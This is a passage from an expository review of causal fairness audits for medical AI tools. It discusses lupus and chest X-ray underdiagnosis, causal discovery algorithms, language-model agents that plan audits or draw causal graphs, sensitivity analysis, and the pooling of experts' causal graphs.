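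The sign of the indirect effect seems inconsistent in the paper. Its formula, the one given earlier, runs from men to women and needs a minus sign when the effects are added up. The paper's totals, however, add the direct and indirect effects without one, so the published figures seem to run from women to men, and from white to Black patients. Kashyap and colleagues read the positive figure for heart attack that way, as a sign that records typical of men raise the risk. But they take the positive figure for diabetes to mean that records typical of white patients raise it, and connect this to older formulas that underestimate Black patients' risk. If the totals are right, the diabetes model instead rates people with records typical of Black patients as higher risk.

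The estimates are also hard to make. Kashyap and colleagues simulated data with known effects. With 750 mediators and 50,000 patients, the average error was 39% for the direct effect and 64% for the indirect effect. Keeping only the 20% of mediators that best predicted the outcome cut these errors to 11% and 18%. But with 1,250 mediators and the same number of patients, the same step roughly doubled both errors. Because the simulated data followed the Standard Fairness Model by design, the simulation could test the accuracy of the estimates but not whether the template fits real patients.

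### What the corrections cost

Kashyap and colleagues then tried to shrink the effects they considered unfair. Resampling reweights the data to block the path from the attribute. The penalty method switches each patient's race or sex during training and adds a penalty when this changes the prediction through a path. Two simpler methods drop inputs. One drops those that differ most between groups, and the other, greedy selection, weighs that difference against how useful each input is for prediction. Each table cell gives the model's AUC and, in brackets, the effects the correction was meant to reduce.

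| Correction | Heart attack (direct, indirect) | Lupus (direct) | Diabetes (direct, indirect) | Schizophrenia (direct, spurious) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.812 (0.073, 0.153) | 0.625 (−0.038) | 0.723 (0.033, 0.059) | 0.759 (0.120, −0.069) |
| Leave out race and sex | 0.814 (0.058, 0.149) | 0.726 (−0.089) | 0.722 (0.047, 0.049) | 0.756 (0.014, −0.066) |
| Resampling | 0.808 (0.007, 0.107) | 0.699 (−0.022) | 0.743 (0.020, 0.041) | 0.732 (0.008, −0.061) |
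| Greedy selection | 0.757 (−0.005, 0.074) | 0.577 (−0.007) | 0.682 (−0.010, 0.018) | 0.758 (−0.004, −0.063) |
| Drop the inputs that differ most | 0.695 (−0.006, 0.027) | 0.680 (−0.009) | 0.641 (0.000, 0.014) | 0.698 (0.007, −0.042) |
| Penalty on all three effects | 0.663 (−0.032, 0.029) | 0.654 (−0.002) | 0.689 (−0.011, 0.009) | 0.739 (−0.003, −0.066) |

No method worked best for every disease. Leaving out race almost removed the direct effect in schizophrenia, but leaving out sex more than doubled it in lupus. In heart attack and schizophrenia, at least one method removed the direct effect with almost no loss of accuracy. Reducing the indirect effect lowered accuracy much more, probably because that effect runs through the symptoms and test results that a model needs. Training for equalized odds left three of the four models no better than chance.

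These losses in accuracy are measured against the recorded diagnoses. If clinicians missed some heart attacks in women, a model that detected them would be scored as less accurate, so some of the measured loss may come from bias in the records. The lupus figures are also unstable. The baseline model, which was given each patient's sex, had an AUC of 0.625, and the model without sex or race had 0.726, although sex is one of the strongest known predictors of lupus.

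### Is the lupus gap bias against men?

Lupus is an autoimmune disease that can damage the joints, skin and kidneys. Kashyap and colleagues attributed the direct effect of sex on its diagnosis to "direct bias against men" and chose to reduce that effect. But lupus is far more common in women. Howren, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of race and sex on lupus diagnosis in primary care*, cite registry estimates of 128.7 cases per 100,000 women and 14.6 per 100,000 men.

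The direct effect is the part of the gap that does not pass through the recorded variables. If an unrecorded biological factor makes women more susceptible, the direct effect includes its influence as well as any influence of doctors' assumptions. Researchers cannot separate the two using records alone, as in the earlier example of the 50 missed women.

A rheumatologist would first ask how likely lupus is in a man and a woman with the same findings. Suppose the findings are 500 times as likely in people with lupus as in people without it. Starting from the registry figures, the probability of lupus is about 39% for the woman and 7% for the man. Removing the direct effect requires a tool to give them the same risk. In a population with equal numbers of each sex, that risk would be about 26%, which underestimates the woman's risk and overestimates the man's.

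If missing a case of lupus is 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary blood test, testing is worthwhile whenever the probability of lupus exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. Both patients' probabilities are above that, so a good doctor can think lupus less likely in the man and still test him. A doctor who never considers lupus in him has made a mistake.

Kashyap and colleagues cite an experiment by Simard and colleagues, published in 2022, in which rheumatologists were less likely to diagnose lupus when the description of a patient with the disease said the patient was a man. Howren and colleagues ran a larger version with 1,031 American primary care doctors. Every doctor read about the same fever, joint pain, fatigue and sensitivity to sunlight, but the patient's race and sex varied at random. The doctors named their three most likely diagnoses, then saw blood results and gave a final diagnosis.

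| | Black woman | White woman | Black man | White man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lupus among the first three diagnoses | 72% | 68% | 60% | 55% |
| Lupus in the final diagnosis | 70% | 66% | 60% | 60% |

The first row is good evidence for a direct arrow from a patient's sex to the doctor's diagnosis, because the facts were identical. Across both races, 70% of doctors thought of lupus when the patient was a woman and 58% when the patient was a man. The blood results narrowed this gap from 12 points to 8. The differences between the four final figures were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

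A rough calculation suggests that this arrow does not explain most of the gap in real records, and the experiment does not show that it does. If men with lupus get a diagnosis 0.82 times as often as women with lupus (58/70), a true ratio of about 7 women to 1 man would appear in the registries as about 9 to 1. If two doctors in a row had the same bias, a true ratio of about 6 to 1 would appear as about 9 to 1.

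Real consultations could be better or worse than this. Howren and colleagues warn that written cases may trigger exam-style thinking. For *Misdiagnosis, Missed Diagnosis, and Delayed Diagnosis of Lupus* (2024), Bane, Falasinnu and colleagues interviewed 41 rheumatologists about the earlier result. One theme was that written cases are an imperfect proxy for meeting patients, but the rheumatologists also described learning about lupus in terms of race or sex. According to the Lupus Foundation of America's *Study Finds Diagnostic Bias May Contribute to Misdiagnosis*, the rheumatologists identified causes of delay and misdiagnosis especially among white men.

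Bias may also contribute to the parts of the gap that Kashyap and colleagues did not target. The usual first test for lupus looks for antinuclear antibodies (ANA), which attack the patient's own cells. In the experiment, 79% of the doctors who had thought of lupus ordered an ANA test, compared with 53% of those who had not. A man whose doctor does not suspect lupus is therefore less likely to have a positive result in his record, and the template counts the effect of that missing result as indirect. Men may also see doctors less often because, as Howren and colleagues mention, traditional masculine norms can discourage them from seeking care. If being male reduces visits, visit frequency is a mediator, but the template classes it as a confounder and counts its influence as spurious.

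### Data that could separate prevalence from bias

*Update on prevalence of diagnosed systemic lupus erythematosus* reports 266 diagnosed women and 26 diagnosed men per 100,000 in one commercial insurance database, and 259 and 27 in Medicaid. These ratios of about 10 to 1 could reflect biology, missed diagnoses or both, and larger collections of recorded diagnoses would not show which.

A registry that applies fixed criteria to medical charts gives better evidence, because it relies less on each doctor's label. Somers, Marder and colleagues (2012), in *'MiLES' population-based survey of the incidence and prevalence of systemic lupus erythematosus*, searched hospitals, specialists and other sources in a Michigan population of 2.4 million. They counted patients who met standard classification criteria and used the overlap between sources to estimate how many cases they had missed. Lupus was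 still 10 times as common in women as in men. This suggests the gap does not come mainly from doctors withholding the label from men who clearly qualify. It is weaker evidence about men whom nobody tested, because their charts would not contain the findings the criteria require.

To find those men, researchers would have to test people whom no doctor suspected of having the disease, as UK Biobank did for diabetes and anaemia. The US military has some of what they would need. *Gender Differences in the Pathogenesis and Outcome of Lupus* describes its store of blood samples, taken when people join and about every two years afterwards. Everyone in the service has ready access to care and must have regular physical examinations, which reduces differences in how often men and women see a doctor. But the review's cohort included 130 people who already had a diagnosis, half of them women, so it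 cannot be used to count missed cases. A study designed to count them would test samples from randomly chosen men and women, then examine everyone with suspicious antibodies, since antibodies alone do not prove disease.

Severity is weaker evidence. Howren and colleagues cite a registry in which men with lupus had kidney inflammation 1.6 times as often as women. Late diagnosis would produce this pattern, but so would a disease that is inherently worse in men. Doctors also have less experience of lupus in men. *Impact of sex disparities on the clinical manifestations*, a meta-analysis of how lupus appears in each sex, covered 16 studies with 10,331 women and 1,603 men, all already diagnosed.

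Correcting the model would not find the men with undiagnosed lupus either. They are labeled healthy in the training data, and removing the direct effect of sex does not change those labels.

### Medical knowledge that the template still needs

Kashyap and colleagues say their mapping removes the need to know each disease's causal system. That is true of the arrows within the record, but they still rely on medical literature for two decisions. They examined sex in lupus and race in diabetes because earlier studies reported disparities there, and they chose which effects to reduce by comparing their estimates with those studies. They add that picking a final model would require further discussion with clinical experts.

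Interpreting an effect also depends on the literature. In the data, being Black had a similar positive direct effect for schizophrenia (0.018) and diabetes (0.014). For schizophrenia, Kashyap and colleagues cite studies showing that clinicians interpret emotional symptoms differently in Black patients and diagnose the disease too often, so it is reasonable to call the effect bias. They also call the diabetes effect overdiagnosis, but they cite evidence that diabetes really is more common among Black Americans, probably because of socioeconomic disadvantage, which the record mostly leaves out. The template produces both numbers in the same way, so it cannot be used to distinguish bias from a real difference in prevalence.

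Choosing attributes from known disparities also makes unknown disparities harder to find. In the heart attack task, race is one of the confounders, so the analysis does not report its effect on the diagnosis.

### How algorithms infer a graph from data

The template puts every symptom, test and treatment into one group, so it cannot show which of them carries an effect. Causal discovery algorithms look for the individual arrows.

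The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts with a line between every pair of variables, then deletes lines based on correlations in the data. Suppose an Alzheimer's dataset records sex, brain volume and score on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short test of memory and thinking. If sex and test score are correlated overall, but not among patients with the same brain volume, the algorithm deletes the line between sex and test score and keeps the other two.

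The algorithm then tries to add directions. If sex and test score both affected brain volume, they would be unrelated in the population as a whole, but they are related in the data. The other three ways of directing the two lines fit any data equally well, as with A, B and C earlier, so the algorithm returns lines without arrowheads, which stand for all three graphs. Neither brain volume nor a test score can change a person's sex at birth, so here the arrows must run from sex to brain volume to test score. The direction is rarely so obvious for two clinical variables, such as sleep and mood.

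Other algorithms search for the graph with the best score. They cannot try every graph, because 11 variables allow more than 10²² graphs without loops. Greedy equivalence search (GES) adds arrows and then removes them, as long as each change improves a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. NOTEARS and DAGMA treat the arrows as adjustable weights and look for the best-fitting weights that do not form a loop.

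All these methods depend on assumptions. PC, for instance, assumes that effects do not cancel out exactly, which is risky in a fairness audit, where one path may favour women and another men. Small samples are a more common problem. With 100 patients and a 5% significance test, PC treats a correlation below about 0.2 as zero and deletes the line between the two variables. An auditor who sees no arrow in the finished graph may then conclude that the attribute has no effect.

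Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu (2025), in *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare*, recommend treating biological networks as candidates to test by experiment. Auditors can occasionally run such a test, as in the lupus experiment, which qualifies because the researchers set the patient's sex themselves.

### Language models in place of experts

Language models could supply the missing background knowledge, since they are trained on far more medical text than any panel has read. Ionescu and colleagues tested whether such models could plan an audit of tools for colorectal cancer in people under 50. Their system has two agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with some independence. The first searches a collection of 39 articles, 22 about disparities and 17 included as distractions, and summarises who is at a disadvantage and why. The second uses that summary and a library of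 fairness measures to recommend which attributes to compare and how.

Each agent's text was scored against a short reference statement. Ionescu and colleagues drafted the first statement, and a researcher and a clinician who specialise in the disease revised it. It lists Black and Hispanic patients, people of lower socioeconomic status and men. A fairness researcher reviewed the second, which recommends equal opportunity, equal false negative rates and, if feasible, equalized odds. The scores below are averages of 100 runs and measure how similar in meaning the agents' text was to these statements, with a maximum of 1.

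| Model (billions of parameters) | Disparities: model alone | Disparities: agent with articles | Attributes and measures: model alone | Attributes and measures: agent with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.775 | 0.802 | 0.605 | 0.686 |
| GPT-OSS (20) | 0.771 | 0.814 | 0.720 | 0.725 |
| GPT-OSS (120) | 0.788 | 0.830 | 0.713 | 0.733 |

Access to the articles improved every model's summaries of disparities, but it made a clear difference to the choice of attributes and measures only for the smallest model.

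The quality of the advice is harder to judge because, as Ionescu and colleagues acknowledge, similarity does not measure factual or clinical correctness. A summary that reversed the reference's claim that women survive longer than men could still score well because it would use nearly the same words. A reader cannot tell whether 0.80 is impressive without the score of a deliberately wrong answer for comparison. The reference is also imperfect. The statement recommends both equal opportunity and equal false negative rates, which are the same condition because the false negative rate is one minus sensitivity.

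The agents also worked only from published disparities, as Kashyap and colleagues did. The agents did not examine a tool's errors or draw a causal graph, so the experiment is more relevant to the choice of attributes than to the causal model.

Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, asked a language model to draw the arrows in a causal graph. Their main test used a published Alzheimer's graph with 11 variables and 19 arrows, along with data simulated from it, so the correct answer is known but describes simulated patients. They gave the model, GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, only the variables' names and descriptions.

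Nagesh and colleagues compared three ways of asking a language model for a causal graph. One asks about each pair of variables separately, and another works outwards from one variable at a time. Their own method asks for three complete graphs, ranks them with a fixed formula, and has the model merge the best two and revise the result. Ordinary code then removes any loops. Their method takes three requests, whereas the pairwise method needs 55. They also ran four causal discovery algorithms on data from 100 simulated patients.

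They scored each graph by its F1 and its number of errors. F1 combines the share of drawn arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows that were drawn, and a perfect score is 1. The number of errors is how many arrows someone would have to add, remove or reverse to get the true graph. For the language model, both figures are averages over five runs.

| Method | F1 | Errors | Found the true path from sex to test score |
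|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, whole graphs | 0.69 | 9.4 | 0 of 5 runs |
| Language model, one variable at a time | 0.65 | 13.0 | 2 of 5 runs |
| Language model, pair by pair | 0.59 | 17.8 | 1 of 5 runs |
| GES | 0.65 | 12 | Yes |
| DAGMA | 0.52 | 18 | No |
| NOTEARS | 0.43 | 21 | No |
| PC | 0.31 | Not scored; some lines had no direction | No |

The language model matched or beat the best algorithm without seeing any data. It had no such advantage on a larger, 20-variable graph of heart disease in newborns, where the whole-graph method averaged an F1 of only 0.30. Models have improved greatly since 2024, so a current one would probably score higher.

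The last column matters most for a fairness audit. In the true graph, sex affects the test score only through brain volume, and the effect is clearly negative (−0.572). Nagesh and colleagues re-estimated this effect from every discovered graph, and in 12 of the 15 language model runs the verdict differed from the true graph's. The whole-graph method, which had the best overall score, led to the wrong verdict in all five of its runs. In four of them, sex had no arrows, so the estimated effect was exactly zero and an auditor would have seen no disparity to investigate.

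The revision step caused much of this. Its instructions told the model to remove weakly justified arrows, and in three of the four runs where the merged graph still had an arrow from sex, the model deleted every such arrow. The pairwise method made the opposite mistake and added a direct arrow from sex to test score in four runs, one of which produced a confident estimate of an effect in the wrong direction. GES reached the right conclusion partly by luck, because it found nine routes from sex to test score whose large effects mostly cancelled out.

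A high overall score can hide this kind of failure. If a graph had all 18 other arrows right and lacked only the one from sex to brain volume, its F1 would be 0.97, but an audit based on it would still show no effect of sex. This would be true however good the language model that produced the graph was. The Standard Fairness Model avoids the error because it always allows the protected attribute to affect everything downstream, but it does not show which variables carry the effect.

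Nagesh and colleagues suggest changing the revision step so that the model keeps every arrow that starts at a protected attribute unless it gives a reason to delete it. Clinicians could also check those arrows. In the Alzheimer's graph, they would answer 10 questions about sex instead of 55 to cover every pair of variables.

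## Whether the choice of causal model changes an audit's result

Asking clinicians to check the arrows that start at a protected attribute is worth their time only if a wrong arrow would change an audit's conclusion. Some results are the same under any causal graph, such as the gap in sensitivity between women and men for a given tool and set of diagnoses. An auditor can also test whether the tool's output depends on the "sex" field, without a causal graph, by switching that field in every record and rerunning the tool.

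The choice of graph matters when the auditor asks why a gap exists. Suppose that 40% of the men and 20% of the women in a hospital's records smoke, and that 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers die within a year, regardless of sex. The death rate is then 18% for men and 14% for women. If the graph has an arrow from sex to smoking, smoking is a mediator and the four-point gap is an indirect effect of sex. If the graph treats smoking as correlated with sex but not caused by it, smoking is a confounder and the whole gap is spurious, meaning that sex has no effect on death. The records are the same in both cases, but an auditor who wants to remove indirect effects would act only in the first.

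In *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua warn that small changes to an assumed causal graph can greatly change fairness estimates. Most tests of this have used non-medical data.

### Two graphs of heart failure

One exception is *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, from the group that tested language models on the Alzheimer's graph. The researchers used records of 299 patients with heart failure. The records cover 13 variables, including gender, age, smoking, several blood results, whether the patient died, and ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the heart pumps out with each beat. The researchers drew a reference graph using published research and help from one medical expert, then ran four causal discovery algorithms on the records.

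The reference graph links 27 of the 78 possible pairs of variables. The table ignores the direction of the arrows.

| Algorithm | Reference links found (of 27) | Links not in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| PC | 7 | 4 |
| FCI (a version of PC that allows for unrecorded common causes) | 7 | 4 |
| GES | 6 | 1 |
| ICA-LiNGAM | 10 | 3 |

Even the best algorithm recovered only 37% of the expert's links. The expert could still be right about the rest, because with 299 patients the PC algorithm treats any correlation below about 0.11 as zero.

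The researchers then estimated the effects of gender on death twice, once with the expert's graph and once with FCI's.

| Effect of gender on death (percentage points) | Expert's graph | FCI's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | −6.88 | +3.17 |
| Indirect | −4.48 | +5.03 |

Both effects changed sign, probably mainly for the same reason as in the smoking example. Under FCI's graph, ejection fraction was the only mediator left, and the contribution of every other variable moved from the indirect effect to the spurious one.

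The numbers are too noisy to support a conclusion. Under the expert's graph, the standard deviations of the direct and indirect effects were above 39 points, about four times the size of the changes. Neither direct effect was statistically different from zero, and two noisy estimates of an effect that is really zero will have opposite signs about half the time.

The expert's graph also contains loops, which are medically realistic because a weak heart can harm the kidneys, kidney disease can cause anaemia, and anaemia makes the heart work harder. But the standard definitions of direct and indirect effects assume a graph without loops. A data set with one measurement per patient cannot show which problem came first, so separating the effects within a loop would require repeated measurements.

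The comparison was also narrow because it used only FCI's graph, although ICA-LiNGAM's was closer to the expert's. The outcome was death, which does not depend on a doctor's judgement, so the study does not address the gap between disease and recorded diagnosis that causes the most trouble in diagnostic audits. It is good evidence that two graphs of the same patients can sort the variables very differently, but weak evidence about how much this changes the estimated effects.

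### One arrow in a model of credit risk

Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, simulated two loan officers who judged the same German applicants. Their causal graphs were identical except that one had a direct arrow from gender to credit risk. He fitted both models to 700 applicants and used them to assess 300 others, granting a loan when the predicted chance of good credit was at least 70%.

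| | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.563 | 0.555 |
| Women approved | 24% | 44% |
| Men approved | 83% | 61% |
| Gap in approval | 59 points | 17 points |

The two officers disagreed about 65 of the 300 applicants, although neither was noticeably more accurate. The data also did not show which officer was right about the disputed arrow. Its estimated strength was 0.383, but a value of 0.003, which would mean almost no effect, was only two standard errors away.

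The size of the difference is partly due to the set-up. The two models' predictions differed by only about four points, but applicants' predictions were clustered so closely that this small shift moved many of them across the 70% cut-off. Both models were also barely better than chance.

More importantly, each officer used his graph to make the decisions. The experiment therefore shows that one arrow can change a tool built on the graph, not that it can change the audit of an existing tool. The closest it comes to an audit is Álvarez's test of how approvals in both models would change if every applicant were a woman instead of a man. Approvals fell by 45 points in the model with the arrow and rose by 10 points in the model without it.

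### The chest X-ray dispute

Researchers have had this argument about chest X-ray diagnosis. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public collections of chest X-rays, 707,626 images in all, to predict the label "no finding". This label means that the radiologist's report mentions none of the listed diseases. The underdiagnosis rate was the share of ill patients whom the model labelled "no finding".

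In MIMIC-CXR, the only collection with data on race and insurance, the rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid. Patients who belonged to two of these groups usually had even higher rates. In the smallest collection, from a research hospital that admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying, men and people over 80 had the highest rates, though the figure for people over 80 was based on very few X-rays.

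The groups whose illnesses the model missed most often also had the fewest false alarms. Random error would have raised both rates, so Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the model was selectively labelling these patients as healthy. Doctors already underdiagnose several of the same groups, and the model seemed to be making the problem worse.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that the data alone could have produced this pattern. Healthy X-rays are more common in some groups than in others. In CheXpert, one of the collections, 7% to 9% of X-rays from women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 14% to 21% from women under 40. When groups differ this much, a single cut-off will give them different error rates even if every label is correct.

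In a hypothetical example, 4% of ill people's X-rays look clean, 6% look ambiguous and 90% look abnormal. Among healthy people, the shares are 60%, 20% and 20%. A tool calculates the probability that each kind of X-ray is labelled "no finding" in each age group, and gives that label when the probability is at least 30%. It doesn't need to be told the patient's age, because it can infer age from a chest X-ray.

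Among older patients, 8% are healthy. Among younger patients, either 20% are healthy, or only 8% are and doctors have wrongly recorded "no finding" for half of the ill patients whose X-rays look ambiguous.

| | Older patients | Younger, if more are healthy | Younger, if doctors mislabelled some |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients called healthy, scored against the labels | 4% | 10% | 7% |
| Healthy patients called ill, scored against the labels | 40% | 20% | 15% |
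| Ill patients called healthy, in truth | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Both possibilities reproduce the pattern that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found, with more missed illness and fewer false alarms in the younger group. The gap is real in each case, but the action needed differs. If doctors mislabelled some patients, correcting the labels would bring the younger group's rate of missed illness down to 4%. If younger patients are healthy more often, relabelling would change nothing, and the tool could miss less illness among them only with a stricter cut-off, which would double their false alarms.

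Bernhardt and colleagues also pointed out that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each collection at random into training and test images, so any bias in the training labels was also in the test labels. A model that had learned the doctors' bias would agree with those labels and might show no gap, while a fair model would appear to make mistakes whenever it correctly spotted disease in a mislabelled patient. The labels were unreliable in any case, since software had extracted them from written reports. CheXpert's software had an F1 score as low as 0.76 for "no finding" when compared with radiologists.

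The critics did not claim that the models were fair, and their evidence on prevalence covers only part of the original result. That evidence is strong for age but weaker for race, because the prevalence figures come from CheXpert while the racial gaps came from MIMIC-CXR. Even in CheXpert, 9% of Black women over 40 and 7% of white women over 40 had "no finding", a difference too small to explain much of the racial gap.

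Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, raised a related objection, and Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues answered both letters in a joint reply that year. In their original paper, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when disease prevalence differs between groups, because a patient whom the tool wrongly sends to the back of the queue is harmed however common the disease is in their group. They also acknowledged that the labels might contain the doctors' bias.

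The argument about harm is convincing, and Bernhardt and colleagues accepted that the consequences for patients could be equally bad whatever the cause. But it doesn't tell the hospital how to fix the problem. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues themselves doubted the obvious remedy, a separate cut-off for each group, because cut-offs for small groups would be imprecise, the number of cut-offs would multiply with every added attribute, and race has no clear boundaries.

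*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* applied the same measure to a newer kind of model and found that underdiagnosis rates for women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 differed by about 20 points. Groups with more missed illness again had fewer false alarms, so the result can be interpreted in the same two ways and does not settle the dispute.

### Prevalence, presentation and annotation

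Two of the three critics, Jones and Glocker, later developed the objection into a general scheme with other co-authors. Jones and colleagues start from an unbiased data set in which each scan contains signs of the disease and signs of the patient's group, such as sex or age. Once a model has the signs of disease, the signs of the group don't help it predict the label. An arrow from the protected attribute to the disease, to the way the disease looks on a scan, or to the label can introduce bias. The earlier example of the 50 missed women involved the arrows to the disease and to the label. Jones and colleagues call a difference in how the disease looks on a scan a presentation disparity.

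| Disparity | The attribute affects | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Who in the data has the disease | Patients of some races have less access to a skin clinic, which distorts how common skin cancer appears to be among them | Resample or reweight the training data |
| Presentation | How the disease looks | Some areas refer patients for ultrasound later, when the disease is more advanced | Collect better data |
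| Annotation | The recorded label | Doctors apply different standards to similar scans | Have experts relabel the scans |

Jones and colleagues give the first two remedies, and Bernhardt and colleagues give the third. Resampling suits a prevalence disparity because the relation between the scan and the disease is the same in every group, and only the proportions of patients with the disease are wrong. With an annotation disparity, the same shadow on the lung is labelled "disease" in one group and "no finding" in another, so giving more weight to the mislabelled patients would reinforce the error in the model.

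Presentation disparities are the hardest to correct. Jones and colleagues doubt that any general technical method exists, because the model has learned what late-stage disease looks like and was trained on few early cases from those areas. Adversarial training, a common technique, penalises a model for keeping information about the patient's group. It can help with prevalence disparities, but where group and disease affect the same features of the scan, it may also remove the signs of disease.

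Some disparities do not need to be corrected. Breast cancer can look different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density. A model should learn both appearances, but it may still work better for one sex. Jones and colleagues conclude that where presentation differs, a performance gap between groups is not a meaningful measure of bias on its own. An auditor who wrongly assumes a prevalence disparity could therefore spend months adjusting a model to close a gap that comes from the limits of the scan.

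The chest X-ray results may also contain a presentation disparity. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that the ill patients whom the model missed were more likely than other ill patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs. If younger patients more often have illnesses that are hard to see, the model will miss more of these patients even if the labels are perfect.

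Nobody knows how common each disparity is in practice. A 2026 review, *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, sorted the sources of bias named in published studies. Unrepresentative data accounted for 38% of the mentions and labelling for 19%. The review notes that these figures show how often researchers report a source, not how much of any gap it causes. They may understate labelling problems, because researchers can check the make-up of a data set from the data alone but need outside evidence to find bad labels.

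### An audit that seems to need no graph

Some methods appear to avoid the problem by altering the patient's attribute in the image. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment in medical imaging*, trained a generative model to redraw a chest X-ray as if the patient were of another race or sex, with everything else unchanged. They ran the diagnostic model on both versions and tested statistically whether its predictions differed. On CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, the test detected about 96% of strongly biased models, but it also flagged about 15% of the least biased ones. In synthetic data, it flagged 22% of fair models.

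The method still assumes that the attribute and a set of other factors independent of it cause the image. To satisfy this, the generative model removes from its description of the image whatever predicts the attribute. If an illness is more common in older people, some signs of the illness also predict age, and the redrawn image may lose or gain them. The diagnostic model would then be right to change its prediction, but the test would count the change as bias. So the method suits attributes that have no effect on the disease, and an auditor needs medical knowledge to identify them.

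### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

When nobody can settle a graph, the auditor can ask how wrong it would have to be to overturn the result. This is called sensitivity analysis. Suppose an unrecorded factor raises the chance of a diagnosis by γ and, among patients with otherwise identical records, is more common in one group by δ. If its effect is the same in both groups, it adds

γ × δ

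to the apparent direct effect of belonging to that group. The auditor then looks for values of γ and δ that would explain the whole estimate.

In Kashyap and colleagues' diabetes data, the estimated direct effect for Black patients compared with white patients was 0.014. Poverty, which the records mostly omit, would account for all of it if it raised the chance of a diagnosis by 5 percentage points and was 28 percentage points more common among the Black patients, since 0.05 × 0.28 = 0.014. Both figures are plausible, so this estimate is weak evidence that doctors diagnose Black patients too readily. Poverty would be much less likely to account for an effect of 0.14, because the product of the two figures would have to be ten times as large.

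The same approach works for missed diagnoses. In the earlier example of the 50 missed women, the tool's true sensitivity for women was 100% minus the share of ill women whom doctors had missed. An auditor who tolerates a 10-point gap can therefore pass such a tool only if doctors missed no more than 10% of ill women.

With sensitivity analysis, clinicians judge how strong an arrow could plausibly be rather than whether it exists. This is a disadvantage if the Perth specialists are typical, because they disagreed little about the arrows in their urinary infection graph but almost fourteenfold about one of the numbers. Still, an auditor often needs only an upper limit, and experts who cannot agree on the best estimate may agree that 30%, for example, would be implausibly high.

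### Merging experts' graphs

Another option is to combine several experts' graphs into one. The obvious method, a majority vote on each arrow, can fail by creating a loop even when no expert's graph contains one. Suppose three doctors consider pain, poor sleep and low mood. The first thinks that pain disturbs sleep and poor sleep lowers mood. The second thinks that poor sleep lowers mood and low mood worsens pain. The third thinks that low mood worsens pain and pain disturbs sleep. Each of the three arrows wins two votes out of three, and together they form a loop.

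Richard Bradley, Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved that, with three or more variables, no method of combining experts' causal graphs can meet four conditions together. The conditions are that the method accepts any loop-free graphs from the experts, always returns a loop-free graph, decides whether to include each causal link only from the experts' views on that link and without favouring inclusion or exclusion, and does not simply copy one expert.

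In *Pooling of Causal Models under Counterfactual Fairness via Causal Judgement Aggregation*, Zennaro and Ivanovska (2018) give up the third condition. They consider arrows in order of their distance from the prediction and leave out any that would create a loop. To make the result counterfactually fair, they also delete the protected attribute and everything it affects, and the order of these steps matters.

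In the paper's example, two professors, Alice and Bob, draw causal graphs for choosing PhD students, with gender as the protected attribute. Both think gender affects job experience, but only Alice thinks it also affects the department where a student took a first master's degree, which in turn affects the final mark. If the head of department deletes the variables affected by gender from each graph before combining the graphs by vote, Alice's view is enough to remove department and mark, leaving the cover letter as the only input. If the vote comes first, Alice's arrow from gender to department is dropped because Bob doesn't share it, and the prediction can use department, mark and cover letter.

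The same choice would arise in a hospital. Suppose eight clinicians each have an independent 5% chance of mistakenly drawing an arrow from sex to some blood test. If one vote is enough to remove the test, the chance of losing it by mistake is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If removal takes a majority, that chance is close to zero, but a specialist who is the only one to know about a real sex difference would have almost no influence.

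The pooled graph has no numbers, so *Counterfactually Fair Prediction Using Multiple Causal Models* (2018), by the same two researchers, returns to each expert's own model. For a woman and a man with identical applications, Alice's model gave scores of 4.72 and 2.72, and Bob's gave 3.34 and 2.84. Zennaro and Ivanovska averaged each model over the deleted variables, leaving only department, mark and cover letter to affect the score. Both applicants then scored about 3.02 with Alice's model and 2.31 with Bob's, and the head of department could average the two scores.

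Pooling the experts' causal graphs guarantees equal scores, but in medicine it would discard important diagnostic information. Job experience dropped out although both professors considered it relevant, and a diagnostic tool built this way would lose troponin because sex affects it. Pooling is also better suited to building a tool than to auditing one, because an auditor needs to know that the experts disagreed, and a single merged graph doesn't show this.

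### Keeping rival graphs apart

Álvarez objects to merging graphs for a similar reason. Merging assumes that one true model exists and treats disagreement as noise, when people may be acting on different views of how the world works. He would keep each model separate and measure how far their conclusions differ. He also found that the result depends on the distance measure. At the same tolerance, he found no meaningful difference between his two loan officers with one standard measure, but he did find one with two others.

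The objection to a single true model is less persuasive in medicine than in lending. Whether sex affects troponin is a matter of fact, and when cardiologists disagree about such facts, better evidence can show that some of them are wrong. Until that evidence arrives, it is still sensible to keep separate graphs, and the auditor can repeat the audit under each one that a competent clinician would defend. If the tool passes under all of them, nobody needs to settle the dispute, and if it passes under only some, the auditor knows which arrow to investigate.

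Ten disputed arrows allow up to 1,024 graphs, so in practice the auditor would have to concentrate on the arrows that touch the protected attribute, the disease or the diagnosis. Parametric disagreements, in which people accept the same arrows but not their strength, need the same treatment. When Álvarez gave both loan officers the same graph and changed only the strength of the arrow from gender, their predictions for men differed more than when he deleted the arrow.

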